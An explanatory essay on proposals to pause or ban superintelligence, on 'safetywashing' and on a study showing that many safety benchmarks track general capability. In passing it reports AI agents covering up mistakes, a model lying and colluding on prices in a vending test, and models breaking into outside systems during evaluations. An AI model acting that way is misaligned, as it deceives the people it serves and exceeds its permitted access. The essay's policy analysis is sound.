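The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, on the view that people can slow its development but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research, with the United States and China cooperating. "We're not exactly de-growthers," said Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group. With a fixed date, no one has to prove that it is safe to resume, but the date may turn out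 to be too early or later than necessary.

### Who has to prove what

Evaluations are often inconclusive. Under a conditional pause, development continues after an inconclusive result because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. Advocates of a halt instead want a rule that a developer may not proceed until it has shown that the model is safe.

Critics familiar with safety standards in other industries made this argument in 2023, when companies and evaluators were promoting responsible scaling policies. A company in a hazardous industry normally starts by setting the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. It then searches systematically for ways that harm could happen, estimates how likely each one is, and keeps reducing the risk until it falls below the set level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage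 rate of no more than once in 10,000 years, and the best plants now operating achieve about once in a million years.

Scaling policies gave no figure for acceptable risk. They listed abilities that would be alarming if testers found them, but did not say how likely a catastrophe was if testers found none. One proposed threshold was whether a model would enable most people with a life-sciences degree to make a biological weapon. The critics asked whether it would be fine if only 10% of them could, which nobody can answer without a figure for acceptable risk. The critics also doubted that a list of known worries would be enough, since the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident possible.

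Some versions of the policies let a developer exceed its own limits if a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. Critics thought this clause destroyed the commitment, because every company considers itself more careful than its rivals.

To show what was missing, they asked a few forecasters and safety researchers for informal estimates of the yearly chance that a model Anthropic's policy treated as close to catastrophically dangerous would cause human extinction. The answers ranged from well above 1% to 5%. Even 1% would be a hundred times the rate that American regulators accept for damage to a reactor core, and the harm would be far greater. These are guesses by a handful of people who already worried about AI, so they are weak evidence of the true risk. But they show that a policy can sound strict and still permit a risk that some of the people closest to the subject consider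 enormous.

The comparison with nuclear power has a weakness, which the critics partly acknowledged. The early nuclear industry had too few accidents to estimate a failure rate, so scientists, companies and the public could each hold their own view of the risk. AI developers are in a similar position, and a probability of catastrophe calculated today might be little more than an opinion. The critics replied that the nuclear industry's first estimates were also bad, and that making them was how it learned to make better ones.

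They wanted an independent body to choose experts without conflicts of interest, who would estimate the risks by a public method. They did not conclude that development must stop. That conclusion also requires the premise that no developer can currently show its risk to be below any level the public would accept. This seems likely, since there is no agreed way to calculate the risk.

The argument does not count against every kind of gate, however. Under a licensing law like the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, a regulator could refuse an application simply because the company had explained its model's safety poorly. If the standard of proof were high enough, such a law would in effect halt development.

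### Asking for less than one wants

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed only as Gabe objected to the campaign for scaling policies on different grounds in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023). They had discussed a pause with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and said too many of them believed that stopping would be best but was infeasible. These people thought that anyone who asked for it would sound extreme and lose influence over feasible measures. They therefore preferred to promote those measures and keep quiet about stopping, while avoiding any outright falsehood.

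Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. Their example was the scaling policies, which supporters described as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. People then told Leahy and Gabe that they were in the minority, and that most safety researchers thought there was an acceptable way to keep building stronger models. Every researcher who stayed quiet made it harder for the next one to speak. Leahy and Gabe proposed that prominent organisations jointly announce that all progress towards general AI should stop, and that otherwise there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying. The organisations could then plan openly from that position.

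The word "lying" drew much of the criticism. One commenter pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't hide their preference for $20. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have got anywhere by refusing to compromise.

A bigger difficulty for Leahy and Gabe is that some people who asked for evaluations may have been sincere. One participant in the dispute gave rough estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe under different policies, but warned that the estimates were not well considered.

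| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| Overall estimate | 35% |
| A pause on scaling by executive order in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulatory agency, made law in 2024, that requires scaling policies and safety arguments | 5% |
| A strong worldwide pause of ten years or more, starting with chip production | 3% |

Somebody with these beliefs would sincerely prefer a good regulator to a national pause, and would not gain much more from a worldwide one. But the figures reflect more than the effects of each policy, because a world able to agree on a ten-year pause would probably be handling AI better in other ways. The 5% also depends heavily on the word "good". Another participant asked why anyone should expect such rules to stop a laboratory. Unless every developer had accepted objective tests, a company could always say that the danger was only fairly high and that stopping alone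 would achieve nothing.

Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher behind the scaling policies, for the "loudest silence". Christiano published his views the same day. He wrote that a global, well-enforced pause could reduce the risk further if the world were united on preventing catastrophe, and that good scaling policies were worth having anyway. A statement that gives both its author's ideal policy and the one he is working for answers the complaint about honesty and lets legislators see how much of the difference is due to politics.

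Some advocates came to find the compromise unsatisfying. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* is by a writer who for years recommended that governments "build a pause button" but later decided that its main appeal was that nobody could object to it. The writer's deeper complaint is that the industry is trying to replace human workers. Better evaluations wouldn't address this, because a model could pass every one of them and still replace workers.

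### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas have brought the demand to halt development to Congress. According to The Standard, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office that day, still called the bill "forthcoming". Both bills remain in committee.

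The act would permanently ban superintelligence, which its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, redefined during September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models already match people on a broad range of tasks, so that wording might have outlawed products on sale. The version they introduced covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. It would ban developing or deploying such a system, and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds that the ban extends to owning or funding one.

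The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. A strict reading of the deception criterion could cover models that companies use today, since OpenAI has already published reports of agents that covered up their mistakes. The sponsors also want a new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect developers to repair some of these systems instead of destroying them.

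A separate, temporary pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Taken literally, this would prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault.

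After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could forfeit its assets, or the government could force it to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

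The weakest part of the design is that the pause would end when staff and rules are in place, whether or not there is evidence that researchers have learned to build safe systems. The president would appoint the department's head, and President Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. A president with that view could fill the department quickly, approve lenient rules and end the pause within months. A president who wanted to punish the industry could leave posts empty and prolong the pause indefinitely.

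Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the bill, the kind of openness Leahy and Gabe had asked for. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at DeepMind speaking only for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who shares the concern, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

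The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, urged them to make a pause and a ban their priority "on day 1". The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January. If it passes, Trump could veto it.

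### Amodei's objections to a pause

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The Sanders–Casar bill might let authoritarian states gain ground, because the American pause would begin immediately, while the international agreements it calls for might take years or never come. Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry had raised this objection. The bill relies partly on export controls to slow other countries in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's plan addresses more of this problem by making cooperation with China part of the pause, but it depends on two governments that each want to win.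 Trump told the United Nations that the country that wins superintelligence "wins", and that America was ahead of China "by a lot". If America is that far ahead, it could pause briefly without losing its lead.

Whether a pause is worth the lost benefits depends on how likely catastrophe is and how much a pause would reduce the risk. People would keep the models already on the market, and Casar, who said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, stressed that the bill would not stop all AI. But people could die if better medical research is delayed, which is a serious objection if the risk of catastrophe is small. Amodei does not seem to think it is small. One commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay noted that he implied in a 2023 podcast that the chance was between 10% and 25%, though without a clear time frame. Someone who believes the risk is that high can still oppose a pause, but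 mainly because they think it would fail or make matters worse.

Amodei and the advocates of a halt disagree most directly over his remaining reason, the belief that developers can build AI safely. Westover and Sheffield deny that anyone can now check whether a given model is safe enough. Even if Amodei is right that safe AI is possible, he may be unable to show that the next model is safe. His promise to stop if AI could not be built safely is also in tension with his first reason, competition with authoritarian states. Those states might go ahead even if Anthropic stopped, so he evidently does not think that competition justifies continuing in every case.

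Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that it can slow down. The delay is short, and the company chose its length. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's wider proposals would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

### Deciding what a ban covers

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, a government has to be able to recognise it. The Sanders–Casar definition requires a comparison with human performance "across most domains", so officials would have to decide which domains count and whether to compare a model with an average person or the best specialist. They could not directly test whether a model can disempower humanity, and would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as hacking or copying itself, much as evaluators already do.

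| Part of the act | What it covers | What officials would have to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent ban | Systems that exceed people across most domains or could disempower humanity | How the model compares with people, and the worst it could do |
| Ban on precursor characteristics | Systems able, for example, to evade shutdown or improve weapon designs | Whether the model has any of these abilities |
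| Temporary pause | Systems trained with at least 10^25 operations | How much computing the developer used |
| Charters and approvals | Advanced systems after the pause | Whether the plans and the model meet the department's rules |

The pause has the advantage of being the only option that can work without evaluating the model. An inspector can estimate the computing used in training from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days. The inspector needs access to the data centre and honest records of what ran there, but does not have to worry that the model has hidden abilities or can detect that it is being tested.

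A worldwide pause would be hard to verify because any country with a cluster of that size could break the limit in under two weeks. Inspectors would have to watch all such clusters, including military ones. A computing limit also becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computing. A dangerous model could then fall below the limit while harmless ones still exceed it. Under the bill, the department's head must adjust the limit every year, and the obvious way to choose a new figure is to test what models of different sizes can do.

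The sponsors accept that they need tests. Their announcement, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a pause that lasts until the country has "rigorous federal testing and oversight". Westover and Sheffield's objection to case-by-case regulation would therefore also apply to charters granted after the pause. The department could avoid the most serious part of this problem by treating an inconclusive evaluation as grounds for refusing a charter, but the sponsors leave that choice to rules not yet written.

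## What safetywashing means

People use "safetywashing" for three complaints. One is Westover and Sheffield's fear of a stamp of approval. The others are that companies report a more capable model as a safer one, and that they do token safety work to protect their reputations. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and a law requiring evaluations could ease or worsen any of the problems they describe.

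### Where the word came from

The word is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. In *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Scholl (2022) illustrated greenwashing with a two-acre butterfly preserve that Chevron owns in southern California. The oil company reportedly spent little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist, but he took the spending claim from a book hostile to Chevron.

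Scholl expected the same thing to happen in AI alignment research as the field attracted more money and attention. He already had a candidate in a new company that planned to train models to use every API (an interface through which programs send each other commands) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he knew only what was on the company's website.

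Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. One commenter remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, mostly on Twitter. Scholl had searched before posting and found little, so the claim of earlier use depends on the commenter's memory. In January 2023, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drafted before its writer had noticed Scholl's, applied the word more directly to companies. For example, a company might pick whichever idea of safety suits it, or set up a safety team and show it to journalists but give it little power.

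Critics have since accused governments of safetywashing too. One critic applied the word to the 2025 AI summit in Paris, whose final statement covered safety in a single paragraph, under the phrase "Trust and Safety". In *Anthropic delenda est*, the campaigner Holly Elmore used it for Anthropic's whole claim to be the responsible developer, because she thinks the claim makes people reluctant to oppose the industry.

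### Capability gains reported as safety gains

Safetywashing can happen without dishonesty, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains. Researchers choose a metric to represent a safety goal. More capable models score better on many such metrics, so researchers can raise the score by making their model more capable in general, then report the higher score as progress on safety. But the overall risk may not have fallen, because a more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage.

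One example is preference training, in which developers train a model to give the answers people like best. Developers often described this as teaching the model "human values". But the preferences concerned tasks such as summarising text and writing code, where people prefer a smarter model, so the training partly made models smarter. Truthfulness raises a similar problem. A model can give more true answers because it knows more or because it has become more honest, and greater knowledge is mostly a gain in capability.

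Testing a charge of safetywashing requires measuring safety and general ability together. The charge fails if a method raises the safety score while leaving general ability roughly unchanged, and holds if the score rises only as much as it would in any model of similar ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika made this comparison for image classifiers' ability to notice unfamiliar inputs, known as anomaly detection. More accurate classifiers were generally better at it, but researchers could also improve it without simply raising accuracy. Ren and co-authors later compared safety benchmarks with general ability in a 2024 paper also titled *Safetywashing*.

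People sometimes allege safetywashing on weaker evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and reported low rates of misbehaviour. Andon Labs then had the model run a vending business in a test, where it lied to suppliers, colluded on prices and promised a customer a refund that it decided not to pay. *Alignment and Safety Benchmarks are Cope, and Bring Complacency*, a blog post by edwardf8, connected these results to the idea that many safety benchmarks are really capability benchmarks. The results show that the safety tests missed some bad behaviour, but not that greater capability had raised the safety scores.

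Hendrycks and Mazeika's remedy was the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire that researchers attach to a paper if they claim it reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. The researchers have to explain how the work would help and give evidence that it doesn't merely advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended measuring how much the method improves the safety metric and how it affects a standard measure of general ability.

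A commenter on Scholl's post compared the sheets to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. He argued that researchers can tell a story about how nearly any AI paper reduces existential risk, and that requiring one on a form will produce more safetywashing. One of Hendrycks's employees replied that researchers were already telling such stories to funders in private, where nobody could challenge them. The employee would require the sheets only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding. The commenter is probably right about the written explanations, but the measurements are harder to fake because another laboratory can repeat them.

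When the law requires safety evaluations, the safetywashing critique applies mainly to benchmarks and propensity evaluations. It largely doesn't apply to dangerous-capability evaluations, because more capable models look more dangerous on them. The worst rule would let a developer prove safety with a benchmark score that improves with general ability, since the developer could then comply by building a more capable model. Requiring developers to publish general-ability results beside their safety scores would let outsiders check for this problem.

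### Safety work done for reputation

Investors, recruits and legislators favour companies that seem careful, and seeming careful usually costs less than being careful. Companies therefore have a reason to choose safety work that is cheap and visible. Outsiders can't easily check technical claims. According to *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), companies exploit this weakness both in greenwashing and in exaggerating their use of AI. A company can gain trust without doing the expensive safety work, so it has less reason to do it.

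Selective safety work is easier to document than insincerity. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their promises to the US government. Scale AI earned a point for safety research because it had built a benchmark on weapons of mass destruction. It earned none for reporting safety evaluations, because the researchers found no sign that it had evaluated its own product, Donovan. Scale might have tested Donovan privately, but it had promised to report its evaluations publicly.

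Anthropic faces this charge most often. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, published a statement accusing it of exploiting a reputation for caution while racing towards superintelligence. More than 1,000 people have signed the statement, according to the center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and a less impartial signatory, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI.

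The critics' best evidence concerns the responsible scaling policy that Hubinger helped to draft. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safety measures. The company may have meant the promise at the time, but anyone who took a job there because of it got less than they had expected.

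Anthropic's defenders can point to safety measures that cost it money. In a reply to Calvin of Encode, Amodei listed several, including strict filters on biology questions, a delay to the model Mythos, a clash with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these were expensive, though he thought circumstances had left the company little choice in several cases. Amodei chose the examples himself, so the list doesn't settle much, but it counts against the claim that Anthropic's safety work is purely for show. The strongest evidence would be how a company acts when a safety commitment conflicts with an important launch.

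A legal duty can make promises enforceable. California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a developer could comply while stating that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. Anthropic may already have done something milder. Calvin complained that, alongside its scaling policy, the company had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally.

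Laws against deception apply to companies' safety claims. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. Neely (2026) noted in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* that the suit's legal theory concerns what the company said about the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies, and Brinsa (2026) expects in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that their voluntary safety statements will become evidence.

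The FTC already pursues a related offence, "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do. It brought more than a dozen such cases in 2025, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026). Because the FTC expects companies to have evidence for their marketing claims, a case can depend on a company's records instead of its motives. Vague claims like "safety is our priority" would still be hard to prosecute.

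### Official approval that lets the risk continue

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Safetywashing by approval is similar, but it doesn't require a corrupt official:

1. People worry about a technology and ask governments to limit it.
2. An outside body starts testing the technology, but depends on the companies for access.
3. The tests look for particular dangers and find none, or none that the testers may announce.
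4. Officials and the public treat the result as approval, and the demand for limits fades.
5. The companies continue, and any danger that nobody tested for remains.

An adviser to ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, argued in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* (March 2026) that independent evaluators have ended up helping the companies in this way. He quoted an interview in which METR's chief executive said that METR had done its early work under nondisclosure agreements and had no formal authority to alert anyone to a danger. The adviser knew of no outside evaluation that had forced a company to hold back a model. Like other advocates of a halt, he wanted companies to bear the burden of proof, and he noted that Britain's AI Security Institute says its goal is "not to designate any system as 'safe'".

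He supported the second and third steps well. The fourth is much less certain, and readers who defended evaluators disputed it by listing laws that had passed in the meantime, including the EU AI Act and SB 53. Some credited evaluators with helping to pass them. There would be good evidence for the charge if officials cited a clean test result as their reason for rejecting a limit, and evidence against it if evaluators criticised a developer in public and kept their access. METR may soon provide a case, because in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to company tools and agreed that it could not veto their published risk assessments. Anthropic can still require redactions, but only in categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

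*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use protective technologies to influence the law. Its framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied how file-sharing networks tried to escape copyright. Some of these technologies help a company avoid existing rules. For example, Google and Mastercard shared encrypted data to link online advertisements to purchases in shops. Google argued that neither company could see the other's personally identifiable information, which privacy laws typically protect.

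Other technologies help a company shape future rules, and Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in this group. Companies describe evaluations as rigorous, which suggests that voluntary promises based on them are enough. They also describe the science of evaluation as young, which suggests it is too early for binding law. OpenAI called the science "nascent" in 2023, and in 2024 Amodei, writing about California's SB 1047, gave its youth as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

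These two claims are compatible, since a test can detect some dangers reliably and still be too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge argue that even a useful safety measure can weaken regulation. Both companies have asked for mandatory rules since 2024, which weakens the argument that they use evaluations to avoid all binding law, though the worry remains that they want to write those rules themselves. Mowshowitz made that kind of complaint in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, about a draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress. He thought the bill would have overridden too much state law without a strong enough federal standard in return.

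This complaint is the most relevant of the three to mandatory evaluations. A law could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test by giving them a right of access and a right to publish, and by having the government choose them. Yew and Judge compare the present arrangement to credit rating agencies, which had reason to favor the banks that paid them.

But government backing also makes the result of an evaluation more persuasive. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* praised a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as "an independent crash test" that would stop laboratories "grading their own homework". Crash tests work because engineers know what collisions look like. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe, so passing an evaluation would reassure people more than it should.

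Some critics fear a different kind of capture, in which the tests are strict but still serve the company that asked for them. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* accused Anthropic of lobbying for mandatory testing because it could restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

### Objections to the accusation

A commenter on the 2023 forum post pointed out a weakness in the comparison with greenwashing. Anyone with the data can check an oil company's advertisements against its emissions, but there is no agreed measure of AI safety. The writer replied that people overestimate how settled the measures for climate and animal welfare are. The objection is still strong against sweeping statements such as "this company isn't safe". It is weaker against narrower accusations, because nobody needs a general measure of safety to check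 whether a company ran the evaluation it promised, or whether a safety score rises with general ability.

Safetywashing is harder to identify if the definition depends on intent. Scholl thought that some hotels that ask guests to reuse towels sincerely care about the environment, and that their signs probably do a little good anyway. In 2026 Anthropic wrongly told Claude during some evaluations that it had no internet access, and three models broke into the systems of three organisations before the company noticed. Anthropic later told Congress that the incidents came from a misconfiguration and not from misaligned goals, then withdrew that explanation. An outsider can't tell whether the explanation was meant to mislead or was an honest mistake. A better test is whether a claim gave people a false idea of the risk, whatever anyone intended.

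People can also deceive themselves. A former trainee in AI policy at the European Parliament commented on Scholl's post that he had been doing "something which looks like contributing to AI safety", with little idea of how it would help.

The commenter on the 2023 post also feared that the word would be used to attack anyone with a different view of safety. He thought the arguments that AI could cause human extinction were flimsy and believed the real danger was biased or unreliable systems. Under a definition that counts only extinction, his honest work would look like safetywashing. People who focus on catastrophes face the accusation too. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf of the institute, a research group, said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while focusing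 too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harm.

Some researchers suggest saying "existential safety" when discussing extinction, so that a company can't answer a question about one danger with its work on another. Legislators can prevent the same substitution by naming the harm each evaluation must address. A developer that has reduced bias could still say so, but it couldn't use that work to satisfy a requirement about biological weapons.

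## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed checking whether a safety score rises more than general ability would explain, and tried this on image classifiers. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, made a similar check on dozens of safety benchmarks, mostly for language models. They found that scores on about half of the benchmarks closely followed general ability, so a developer could raise those scores by training a larger model.

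### How the study measured general ability

The comparison needed a single number for how capable each model is. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They arranged the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and then took four steps:

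1. They normalised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than one with similar scores for every model.
2. They computed the matrix's first principal component, PC₁. This is a list of 12 weights, one per benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Of all such lists, it is the one that makes the models' weighted totals differ most.
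3. They multiplied each model's normalised scores by the weights and added up the results. For model i, the capabilities score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
4. They compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, after reversing some safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

A single score, the first principal component, accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' normalised results on 12 benchmarks. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. The share was 78.3% for 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations.

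The scores run from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model. If the 12 weights were equal, each would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. By this estimate, Mixtral averaged roughly 1.4 standard deviations above the group's mean across the benchmarks.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models take two safety benchmarks, X and Y.

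| Model | Rank by ability | Rank on X | d² | Rank on Y | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 36 |

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120. For X, the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, so more capable models are nearly always safer. For Y, it is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, so more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues call this figure the capabilities correlation and write it as a percentage.

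*Safetywashing* treats correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, it reports that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The paper's 12 ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

These percentages are imprecise because the study covers only 26 models. The usual approximation puts a measured correlation of 79% between about 57% and 90%, and one of 33% between about −6% and 64%. Eight of the models belong to the Qwen 1.5 family, so the sample contains less independent information than 26 unrelated models would. The study can reliably distinguish a benchmark at 79% from one at −67%, but not one at 33% from one at 45%.

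Rank correlation also ignores how far apart the scores are. If every model scored between 50 and 51 on a safety benchmark, the correlation could still be 0.9, although the gain would be too small to advertise. The researchers therefore also considered the slope, which is how much the safety score rises as ability increases. A reader commenting on their companion post, *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, suggested that the slope alone might be enough, since a company can use a metric for safetywashing only if it rises a lot with ability. That seems right for measuring how tempting a metric is to misuse, but the correlation is more useful for finding out whether anything besides ability affects the ranking.

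### Which benchmarks follow ability

The table gives the capabilities correlations for chat models.

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 81.2% |
| Oversight of more knowledgeable systems | GPQA | 77.7% |
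| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Resistance to older text attacks | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Lack of bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | GCG (automated) | −28.4% |
| | Human-written prompts | −31.4% |
| | TAP (automated) | −42.8% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Avoiding flattery | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
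| Lack of weapons knowledge | WMDP, by subject | −81.1% to −87.5% |

MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and an AI judge scores the answers by criteria meant to match human preferences. People prefer competent answers, so more competent models tend to score higher. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on it, even though only the chat models had received the training that is supposed to align a model with human preferences.

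GPQA is a graduate-level exam in biology, physics and chemistry. It appears among the safety benchmarks because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. An experiment in which non-experts use an AI system to find the right answers could help researchers understand that problem, but a higher score by the model on its own shows only that it is better at answering science questions.

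ETHICS tests moral knowledge, specifically whether a model can recognise ordinary moral considerations, and larger models have more of this knowledge. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model behaves, and more capable models behaved worse on both. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge are more likely than tests of conduct to track ability, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

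Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer trained it to refuse. On jailbreak benchmarks, more capable chat models were somewhat easier to misuse. Among base models, the correlations between capability and safety scores were much more strongly negative, from −61.5% to −79.2%. A likely explanation is that more capable models are better at carrying out harmful requests, and that refusal training cancels part of this effect. If so, the weaker correlation among chat models reflects developers' safety work.

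The results were hard to predict. Among tests of resistance to hostile inputs, scores on older attacks, which alter words or add misleading sentences, correlated with ability, but scores on jailbreaks did not. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for and against each research area and conclude that alignment theory, the attempt to set research priorities by reasoning from the dangers of advanced AI, is counterproductive. This conclusion goes further than their evidence. They show that people can argue either side convincingly, but they did not test whether theorists could predict the correlations.

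The impartiality of "Safetywashing" is easier to defend because Hendrycks, who co-wrote it, also helped create ETHICS, which turned out to be one of the benchmarks most closely tied to ability.

### A calibration score that mostly measures accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When it is 70% sure, it should be right 70% of the time. This matters for safety because people need to know when to distrust an answer. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better.

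The Brier score is the sum of two terms, each averaged over all the answers. The first is the squared calibration error, (p − c)², where c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The second is a refinement term, p(1 − p), which shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, no matter how poorly calibrated it is.

A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another model is 99% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time. Its squared calibration error is 0.09² = 0.0081 and its refinement term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which add up to a Brier score of about 0.098. The overconfident model gets the lower, and therefore better, score because it is more accurate.

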